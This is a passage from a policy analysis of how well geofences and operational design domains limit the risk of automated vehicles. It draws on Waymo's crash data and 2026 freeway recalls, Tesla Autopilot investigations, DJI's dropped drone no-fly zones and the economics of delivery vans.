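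For fatal crashes, the differences are much larger. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared the 50 most populous US urban areas. Passenger vehicles in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Across the 50 areas, the fatal crash rate was 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during weekday daytimes. Banning driving on weekend nights might therefore reduce deaths more than shrinking the geofence.

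Some of that night-time risk comes from drunk or tired human drivers. An automated vehicle can't be drunk or tired, but it still shares the road with drivers who are, so it would probably face some of the extra risk.

### Freeways and city streets

Until recently most robotaxi geofences left out freeways, which seems odd given human crash records. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates for passenger vehicles in five urban areas. Injury crashes were 1.7 to 2.8 times as frequent per mile on surface streets (all roads other than freeways) as on freeways, and fatal crashes were 1.2 to 5.3 times as frequent. Freeways have no cross traffic and few pedestrians, and barriers usually separate the two directions of traffic.

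Whether injury crashes were deadlier on streets or freeways varied by area. In the area where streets had only 1.2 times the freeway rate of fatal crashes, they had at least 1.7 times the rate of injury crashes. An injury crash there was therefore at least 1.4 times as likely to be fatal on a freeway as on a street. In the area with the ratio of 5.3, injury crashes were more likely to be fatal on streets.

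The mix of crash types also changes with severity. On freeways, rear-end collisions accounted for about half of police-reported crashes but only 9–23% of fatal ones. Single-vehicle crashes made up 6–12% of police-reported crashes and 21–26% of fatal ones. An automated vehicle that is very good at avoiding rear-end collisions could therefore have an excellent overall crash rate without preventing many deaths.

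There are still good reasons to keep a new system off freeways. With a one-second reaction time and the same hard braking as in the earlier examples, a car needs about 89 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with 26 metres from 30 mph, so its sensors have to recognise a stationary object from much further away. If the car can't continue, stopping in its lane is far more dangerous among fast traffic. Human crash rates don't measure how well software handles these problems. Several Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure in 2026.

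A freeway ban therefore lowers the speeds at which an automated vehicle can fail but keeps it on streets, where humans crash more often. Crash rates also vary by location within each type of road. The human injury crash rate on Atlanta's freeways was nearly 3.5 times that on Phoenix's, a larger difference than the one between streets and freeways in any of the five areas.

### How much of Waymo's record comes from its geofence

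Waymo has published enough data to test how much a geofence contributes to safety. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent than the human benchmark. The figures include crashes that were other people's fault, and the comparison covers only surface streets.

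An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, covered a shorter period and found an advantage similar to the one in Waymo's own analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Robotaxi companies have had to report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers seldom report. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo crashed 68% less often than human drivers in the same urban areas, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

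Waymo's benchmark uses Chen and colleagues' adjustment, which weights human crash rates towards the places where the robotaxis drive. The robotaxis therefore didn't necessarily have easier streets than the humans in the comparison, despite the common objection, which Quartz (2026) attributes to analysts, that they drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Removing the 38% adjustment that Chen and colleagues calculated in 2024 would lower that only to about 86%.

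The results also vary between cities in a way that location doesn't easily explain. These are Waymo's figures for injury crashes per million miles:

| Area | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |

The human crash rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times that in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. If the choice of streets mainly determined Waymo's crash rate, it should track the human rate across cities much more closely.

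The rates in the human column are less certain than they look, however. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated a human injury crash rate of 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for injury crashes not reported to the police. Much of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and didn't weight it towards the places where Waymo drives. On their figures, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is about 76% in San Francisco and 81% in Phoenix, which reverses the order of the two cities in Waymo's data. Waymo's overall advantage is large in both studies, but a regulator should be wary of any claim about a single geofence that relies on one choice of benchmark.

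The types of crash are stronger evidence that the driving system accounts for much of the reduction. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Easier streets should reduce both kinds of crash by similar amounts. The difference is what one would expect from a car that monitors the road ahead well but can't control the driver behind it. Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle only 2 times and were rear-ended 13 times in these data, but Waymo's larger dataset shows a similar pattern, with injury crashes falling by 96% at intersections and rear-end injury crashes falling by 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, also finds a pattern consistent with large falls in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

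In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco fell from 2.44 per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024, as it expanded beyond the Sunset. If quiet streets had been responsible for its early record, the rate should have risen. The human rate fell too, though by less, and Waymo's figures for the city come from only 25 crashes over the whole study. The drop is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the geofence was the main reason for Waymo's low crash rate.

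Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people in the cars to hurt, rather than from the geofence or good driving. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' comparison were empty when they crashed. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Empty cars can't explain the whole benefit, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

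The geofence does make other safety measures more practical. Waymo can keep its maps current, test difficult places before opening them to passengers and suspend service in heavy fog or rain. Remote staff also advise cars in confusing situations, and Waymo says they have helped it expand safely. According to a Waymo announcement in September 2026, the system also goes through a formal safety review before deployment. Adjusting the human benchmark for location accounts for easier streets but not for this preparation. Nobody has published results for the same system on unmapped streets without remote help, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 82% is due to the geofence, the driving system or the people supporting it.

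Comparing companies is more useful to a regulator, because a rival can copy Waymo's geofence without copying the rest of its operation. Cruise also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that they crashed more often per mile there than Waymo's did. The two fleets may have driven on different streets and at different hours, so the gap may not reflect driving skill alone. But both had geofences in the same city, so a rule that relaxed oversight for geofenced fleets would have treated them the same. Teoh and colleagues caution that Waymo's results may not apply to other companies or even to Waymo's next locations. A regulator can reasonably accept fewer tests for a smaller area if they cover its hardest streets and hours and use the system that will drive there.

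## What happens when conditions change inside the approved area?

A developer can test every street in an area and still not know what its cars will encounter there next month. If a crew closes a lane, a storm floods a road or police hold back traffic, a car can leave its ODD without crossing its geofence. Waymo's robotaxis encountered all three situations in 2026, in places where their maps allowed them to drive.

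### Detecting a change and responding to it

When conditions change, a driverless car has to detect the change, work out that it matters and reach a minimal risk condition.

Some changes are easier to detect than others. The car's sensors can pick up cones, signs and standing water as it approaches. When a highway agency plans roadworks, the company can also mark the closure on the map before any car sets out, so the car doesn't have to depend on reading a sign at speed. A closure that police set up after a crash won't be on the map, so the car has to rely on its sensors or on a warning from a person.

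A condition can also still apply after the system can no longer detect it. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its fleet over how the cars responded to police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. A human driver who loses sight of an officer will usually assume that the last instruction still holds. The software also needs some memory of the instruction, or it will act as if no officer were there.

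Interpreting the evidence can be harder than collecting it. Cones along the edge of a lane may only mark the roadside, while the same cones across the lane mean nobody should enter. From a distance, a thin film of water on a road can look much like water half a metre deep.

Stopping is usually simple on a slow street, but on a freeway it can be more dangerous than the original problem. Suppose a car stops in a live lane, and the driver behind notices it from 60 metres away, then reacts and brakes as in the earlier examples. At 25 mph that driver stops with about 40 metres to spare, but at 65 mph they hit the stopped car at about 45 mph. The shoulder is a better place to stop, but roadworks may occupy it, and the car may have to cross other lanes to reach it. If the car has already entered a closed lane, stopping there keeps it out of fast traffic but leaves it among workers and machinery.

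The software therefore has to weigh the danger of stopping against the danger of driving on. In a simple version, let p be the probability that the lane ahead really is closed, H_go the expected harm from driving on if it is, and H_stop the expected harm from stopping. Stopping is the safer choice when

p × H_go > H_stop, or p > H_stop ÷ H_go

Suppose that on a quiet street the harm from stopping (H_stop) is 1 and the harm from driving into a closure (H_go) is 20. The car should then stop once the probability of a closure reaches 5%. If H_stop is 10 and H_go is 40 on a freeway, the threshold rises to 25%. These invented numbers illustrate why a car that reliably stops for cones in town may not do so on a freeway. If the developer overestimates the danger of stopping, the car will drive into closures that it has partly detected. Slowing down is often a good compromise, because it gives the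 sensors more time and does less harm than a full stop if there is no closure.

### Closed lanes and a flooded road

Waymo's problems on freeways began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the agency, describes these zones as pre-planned, so the information that would have kept the cars out existed before they set off. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

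Also on 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo said the defect affects faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. This behavior fits the trade-off above, since stopping is riskier on a faster road, though Waymo gave no cause in its filing.

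Waymo narrowed its domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. On 6 May it filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles, with these limits as the interim remedy. NHTSA accepted them temporarily but required an amended report describing the final fix. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect. Later in May, Waymo's cars had trouble with floods in Atlanta and the company suspended service there, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), so the April limits may not have been enough on their own.

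On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one passenger wrote online that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, every one that could drive on freeways without a human.

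The defect Waymo reported to NHTSA was that a car "may enter and drive at speed in freeway construction zones". Waymo said the software might fail to recognise the zone, might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The filing doesn't name those hazards. In the second case, a car could detect the cones and still choose the gap between them as the safer path. Driving "at speed" also means that the cars failed to fall back to something safer once they were inside.

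As a remedy, Waymo updated its fleet between 16 and 29 June with software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures in advance and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Bay Area freeway rides resumed around the end of July.

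### California's freeway ban

The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes two events in November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

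Waymo responded on 6 November with an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had marked off with cones.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on freeways, calling such operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said it acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. It had also concluded that Waymo's earlier corrections hadn't solved the problem.

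To resume driverless operation on freeways, Waymo has to prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards there. The DMV will review the company's corrective steps and has set no timetable. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the order restored live supervision while leaving the company a way to gather this evidence.

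The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The pause covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. On 19 November the company filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over closed lanes. As of 30 November it had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called them "recurrent incursions". Both descriptions could be accurate. The recalls cover 24 entries in total, which is few for a fleet of thousands of cars, but they happened repeatedly under the same condition. The share of closures that the cars handled wrongly would be more useful, but Waymo's June filing doesn't give the number they handled correctly. The 24 entries would be about one in 400 if the fleet met 10,000 closures, or one in ten if it met 240.

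None of the 24 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each entry were an independent trial, this record would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 12% per entry, using a 95% confidence limit. The entries weren't independent, because several cars often entered on the same day and presumably in similar conditions, so the real uncertainty is wider. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't show that the risk is low either, since a car can drive past a road crew at speed many times before it hits anyone.

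The clusters also show how a fleet differs from human drivers. Seven people driving separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake at cones on one day, but seven cars running the same software may well do so, because whatever misleads one can mislead the next. A regulator who hears of a single entry therefore has reason to ask quickly about every other car that will pass that place.

### A narrower domain as the quick remedy

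These events are evidence against using a geofence as a proxy for risk. The freeways and the flooded road were all inside Waymo's operating area, but road conditions had changed, and Waymo's cars detected the change unreliably or responded to it badly.

These incidents also support domain restrictions, because each time the quickest remedy was to narrow the domain. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo imposed new limits the same day, but it was still working on a final fix when it filed the recall 16 days later. After the seven Bay Area entries in May, its safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. A car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, even if nobody has found the fault. The new software took four to six weeks to reach the whole fleet.

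Software fixes were less dependable. Waymo made changes after the Phoenix entries, in June and on 6 November, and more cars entered closed lanes after each change. Its cars have had a similar problem with school buses. In November NHTSA began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop them from illegally passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A regulator who closes a case when the company announces a fix would miss these later failures, so incident reporting has to continue afterward.

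The restrictions also ruled out safe driving. Waymo couldn't reliably tell a closed lane from an open one, so it had to stop driving on whole freeways, most of which had no roadworks at any given time. Some of the trips presumably moved to surface streets, where human drivers have more injury crashes per mile than on freeways. In general, the worse a system is at detecting a hazard, the more safe driving its operator has to give up to avoid it. With better detection, the operator can exclude just the dangerous places and hours, as Waymo tried to do for floods.

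Waymo itself imposed the limits in April and May, and a company with a strong safety culture may often act before a regulator does. But in November, after the three entries near Burlingame, it kept driverless cars on California's freeways, relying on an update that failed within days. The state then intervened, which it could do because it knew about the earlier incidents and had the power to restrict one type of road without suspending the whole service. If the DMV had known only about the November events, it would have found it harder to reject Waymo's description of them as isolated.

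If Waymo had been exempt from incident reporting because of its geofence, the DMV might have had little evidence beyond a widely shared video of the car on Interstate 280. That would be a poor basis for judging whether a correction had worked.

### Zones that emergency officials can draw

California's 2026 rules also let local emergency officials impose temporary geofences at short notice. Under the rules and AB 1777, the state law behind them, officials can send companies a "do not enter" or "restricted area" zone, Sierra Daily News reported. Any driverless car inside must leave, and no others may enter while the incident lasts. AB 1777 requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of the message. If its cars violate the zone, the company may face permit restrictions or a suspension.

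A person who knows about a hazard can redraw the boundary for every fleet at once, which helps with the main weakness of a fixed map. This works even when the cars' sensors can't recognise the hazard. Zoox's cars, for example, might not have detected heavy smoke, but they could have stayed outside a boundary drawn around the fire.

A two-minute deadline is demanding for a company, but a robotaxi travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time, enough to drive into a fire scene and out the other side. The two minutes also start only when an official sends the message. Cars that arrive in the first minutes of an emergency still have to detect it themselves, and firefighters may have the least attention to spare for robotaxis then.

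A car required to leave the zone may not be able to do so safely. If it has reached a minimal risk condition, it has stopped because it couldn't continue, and its way out may lead across fire hoses or through a crowd. If it stays, its passengers may be safe, but it may block a fire engine. The company then needs remote staff who can find it a route, or someone nearby who can drive or tow it away.

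Emergency zones would probably have prevented few of Waymo's freeway incursions. Ordinary roadworks aren't emergencies, and companies can learn about planned ones in advance from the agencies that schedule them. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was moving with the patrol cars, so a fixed zone around it would soon have been in the wrong place. Emergency zones are better suited to floods, large fires and police operations, which tend to stay in one area long enough for most cars heading there to turn away.

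The zones also require their own oversight. A company must be able to receive a message at any hour and reach every car, and the DMV needs position records to check whether any car entered or stayed in a zone. A shuttle operator with one short route needs the same connection as a citywide fleet, because a burst water main can close its only street.

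## Who keeps the system inside its limits?

Waymo runs its own cars, so it can order the whole fleet off the freeways. Tesla and the drone maker DJI sell their products to the public, so they depend largely on millions of owners to keep those products within their limits.

### Four strengths of enforcement

Suppose a carmaker designs an automatic steering system only for motorways. It can state that limit in the owner's manual and do nothing more. It can make the car sound a warning when a driver switches the system on elsewhere, or prevent the system from switching on there. A regulator or another outside party can also check where drivers use the system and act on any breaches.

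| How the limit works | Whom it holds back | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written in a manual | Drivers who read it and choose to follow it | Drivers never see it, forget it or ignore it |
| Triggers a warning | Drivers who would otherwise cross by mistake | Drivers get used to the warning and dismiss it |
| Built into the product | Drivers who would dismiss a warning | The product misjudges the conditions, or someone disables the block |
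| Checked by an outside party | Companies and users who expect a penalty | Records are missing, or the check comes after the harm |

In all four cases, the carmaker could describe the limit in the same words, and the system would perform equally well on motorways. The cases differ in q, the share of operating time spent outside the domain. A block might keep q at 2%, which gave a harm per hour of 1.98 in the earlier invented example. If a line in the manual leaves q at 10%, harm per hour is 5.9, about three times as much.

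An outside check can't prevent the first breach, so it can't replace a block. But a regulator needs outside checks to find out what q is and to notice if the company later weakens the block. Blocks suit some limits better than others. A car can compare its position with a map of motorways, but to enforce a ban on slippery roads it has to estimate the grip of the surface before the tyres slide.

### Tesla Autopilot and its design conditions

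Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the vehicle in front. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and in 2017 it recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. More than six years later, drivers could still switch Autopilot on away from highways.

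NHTSA does have power over safety defects, and it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, divides the remaining 467 into three types. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These included all 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. In 145, the car lost traction, for instance on a wet road. In the other 111, the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer by moving the wheel.

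The 145 crashes on slippery roads are the clearest example of a limit that was written down but not enforced. Tesla's recommendations ruled out using Autopilot in such conditions, but drivers could still use it.

The frontal crashes had more to do with attention. For 109 of them, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. In 59 crashes it was at least five seconds. A car at 65 mph travels about 145 metres in that time, well over the 89 metres it needed to stop in the earlier example. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where NHTSA could trace the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had all passed Tesla's engagement checks, so the checks were a poor measure of attention.

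NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver-assistance systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining permissive operation with weak checks on the driver. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The rival systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically, so drivers had less reason to leave everything to the car.

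A built-in limit to suitable roads would have prevented only some of these crashes. NHTSA's published counts don't separate crashes on roads that suited Autopilot from crashes on roads that didn't, and an inattentive driver can hit a stationary vehicle on a motorway too. In July 2023, in a fatal crash much like the one in Florida, a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across its path. The road had cross traffic, which a car could identify from a map.

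### The recall and what followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, saying that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of the software remedy. One part still let drivers choose to use Autopilot off the highway, but made the attention checks stricter when the car approached traffic controls such as stop signs. Another suspended Autopilot for a week if the car had to force an inattentive driver out of it three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.

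On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a query into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's letter *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software and divides them among the same three types as before. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when the warnings began. The remedy also included a simpler way of switching Autopilot on and off, meant to reduce confusion, but this was optional on existing cars and drivers could reverse it while driving.

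Twenty crashes can't show whether the crash rate fell unless we also know the miles driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy, along with counts of warnings and the dates of suspensions. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the cars (99%) had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure measures only installation. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion.

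Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people use automation, doubts that attention checks can ever be enough. She told Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over the steering, the driver's brain has little left to do, and drivers can watch the road while their minds are "a million miles away". If she is right, carmakers can't rely on better monitoring to make up for not enforcing a system's limits. But a system that enforces them by switching off at a motorway exit returns control to the driver at a busy moment, so it would need to give plenty of warning.

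A built-in limit also depends on the car recognising the condition. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras' performance had degraded. NHTSA found that Tesla began developing an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after Tesla reported a fatal crash from November 2023. In March 2026 the agency moved one of its investigations into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, to a stage that often precedes a recall. That investigation covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In August the agency gave Tesla more time to answer some of its questions, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

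### Whether the driver is responsible

Tesla says the driver is responsible, and it argued this in court over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019 George McGee drove his Model S through an intersection at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said McGee alone was at fault and the car had no defect. In August 2025 a jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla, CBT News reports, and awarded $243 million against the company. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the case was still pending in August.

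The lack of a geofence was one of three defects the plaintiffs alleged. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that geofencing was not industry custom in 2019 and that ordinary buyers wouldn't have expected it. That argument may help Tesla on appeal, because Florida law judges a design by the state of the art at the time of manufacture. It matters less to a safety regulator, since the NTSB had recommended such safeguards two years before the crash.

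The brief's other main argument is stronger. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. A geofence would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road, but it wouldn't have stopped him from speeding or reaching for his phone. It is unclear whether he would have looked away for so long if he had known the car wasn't steering.

A regulator can decide how much to rely on a limit without settling who was to blame for misuse. NHTSA called the misuse of Autopilot foreseeable, and it puts people outside the car at risk whoever is held liable afterwards. A rule that makes drivers responsible protects those people only if it changes how drivers behave.

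### DJI's no-fly zones

Consumer drones provide evidence about boundaries alone, because a person flies them and the quality of an AI system's decisions has little effect. DJI, a Chinese company, has an estimated 90% of the world market, according to Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. In 2015 it added temporary restrictions, such as over forest fires, and let users with a legitimate reason authorise themselves to enter some zones (Fortune, 2015).

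On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now alerts the pilot, who can keep flying. DJI (2025) described the change as returning control to operators. No law had changed. DJI didn't need permission because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, doesn't require manufacturers to install geofences.

Four days before the change, on 9 January, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2025), Peter Akemann launched it from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the damage, flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. FAA restrictions prohibited drone flights near the fire. The collision made a roughly 3-by-6-inch hole in the aircraft's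 wing. The crew landed safely, but the aircraft was out of service for four days, according to *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (Courthouse News, 2025).

The collision happened before DJI removed its no-fly zones, so the removal can't have caused it. The crash is better evidence that the old zones didn't reliably keep drones out. NBC Los Angeles' *Man agrees to plead guilty in drone collision with Super Scooper* (2025) reports that Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofence and that it had failed. Defence lawyers have a reason to say so, and the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention the geofence. But the FBI also said that unauthorised drone incidents over the fires were well into double digits within the first few days, though some of those drones may have been other makes. A geofence around a new fire also works only if the drone receives the airspace closure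 before take-off, which makes it harder to enforce than one around an airport, whose location is fixed.

DJI said it made the change because regulators hold the operator responsible and none had made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. It also said that its old zones didn't always match the FAA's, and that pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones, which could delay rescue work. Adam Welsh, the company's head of global policy, added that users could easily disable the system, so it "was never going to stop a bad actor" (Videomaker, *DJI explains why it dropped no-fly zones*).

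Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, disagreed. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions.

Even if Welsh is right about bad actors, he may be wrong about the value of a block. Suppose 100 pilots are about to fly drones into a closed zone, of whom 90 don't know it is closed and 10 don't care. If a warning turns back 80% of the first group and none of the second, 28 drones enter. If there is instead a block that only the 10 determined pilots can disable, 10 drones enter. The block prevents 18 of the 28 incursions that the warning would allow, even though it stops none of the bad actors. The benefit is much smaller if almost everyone heeds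 warnings.

Counts of incursions before and after the change would help settle this. DJI said similar changes in Europe, which began in January 2024, had brought "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no counts, and Schulman's quoted remarks include none either.

DJI also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that acts as a drone's licence plate. It can help the authorities find a pilot, but it doesn't stop the drone. The drone in Los Angeles weighed under 250 grams, and Remote ID doesn't cover every drone that light, according to the defence-industry site IDGA. The FBI had to ask the public for help identifying the pilot, and prosecutors said he didn't admit the drone was his until agents had searched his home. He was sentenced to 14 days in prison and ordered to pay a fine and $147,000 in restitution. A penalty like that may deter other pilots, but only if they expect to be caught.

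### What a regulator has to be able to see

Before a regulator can count a limit as real, it needs records of where and in what conditions people use the system. Crash reports aren't enough. Tesla largely receives automatic data only on crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. The agency also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed. Even a complete list of crashes wouldn't show how often drivers used Autopilot on unsuitable roads without crashing.

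Location logs make q much easier to measure. If an inspector checks 300 randomly chosen moments of operation and finds the system inside its domain every time, q is below 1% with 95% confidence. The inspector has to choose the moments after the fact so the operator can't prepare for them. For limits on weather or visibility, the inspector also has to compare the log with an independent source such as weather records, because a car that fails to detect fog will record no breach.

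Logs of warnings, refusals and overrides also help show how well a limit is enforced. If a car refuses thousands of attempts to switch the system on outside its domain, removing that block would probably raise q. If drivers override most of the warnings, the warnings enforce the limit little better than an instruction in the manual would.

The regulator also has to know which version of the limit is in force. DJI downgraded its no-fly zones with an app update, and Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of its new attention checks after the recall. If a regulator has relaxed oversight because of a built-in limit, the company should have to give notice before weakening that limit, and the regulator's concession should end if the limit is no longer in force.

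When individuals operate the system, someone must also be able to link a breach to a particular machine and its operator. For drones, this requires Remote ID on every aircraft granted lighter oversight, and receivers near sensitive places. Such tracking reduces privacy, since a full location history shows where a person lives and whom they visit. A car could keep detailed logs on board and send the regulator only totals and breaches, releasing the full record for an audit or after a crash. Without such records, a regulator should assess the system as if people will use it wherever it will switch on.

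## How does commercial pressure widen the domain?

A company whose vehicles stay within their limits still has a financial reason to get those limits raised. Most of the cost of a driverless vehicle is fixed, so each delivery becomes cheaper when the vehicle goes faster, carries more, covers more ground or works longer hours. The low speed or small area that may have persuaded the regulator to relax its oversight therefore costs the company money while the service is running.

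A company can earn a wider domain by showing how its vehicles perform under the new conditions, and the regulator can adjust its requirements to the new risk. The danger is that the limits loosen while the lighter rules that depended on them remain. China's driverless delivery vans, whose numbers have grown very quickly under rules that differ from city to city, show both kinds of widening.

### What a higher limit is worth

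Merchants in Juye, a county in Shandong province, pay 2,600 yuan (just under $400) a month for a van made by Neolix, one of the two companies that dominate the market, according to Qilu Evening News' *Not Only Parcels*. The price includes maintenance and third-party insurance, and it stays the same however many trips the van makes.

Suppose two vans each cost that much and make 10 km round trips for ten hours a day, with 20 minutes for loading and unloading. The first may drive at 15 km/h and carry 200 kg. The second may drive at 45 km/h and carry a tonne.

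| | 15 km/h, 200 kg | 45 km/h, 1 tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Time per round trip | 60 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Trips per day | 10 | 18 |
| Fixed cost per trip | 8.7 yuan | 4.8 yuan |
| Fixed cost per 100 kg | 4.3 yuan | 0.5 yuan |

The calculation overstates the second van's advantage because it assumes full loads and no traffic lights. But it suggests that companies have more to gain from a higher weight limit than from a higher speed limit. Tripling the speed cuts the cost of a trip by about 45%, while the larger payload spreads that cost over five times as much cargo.

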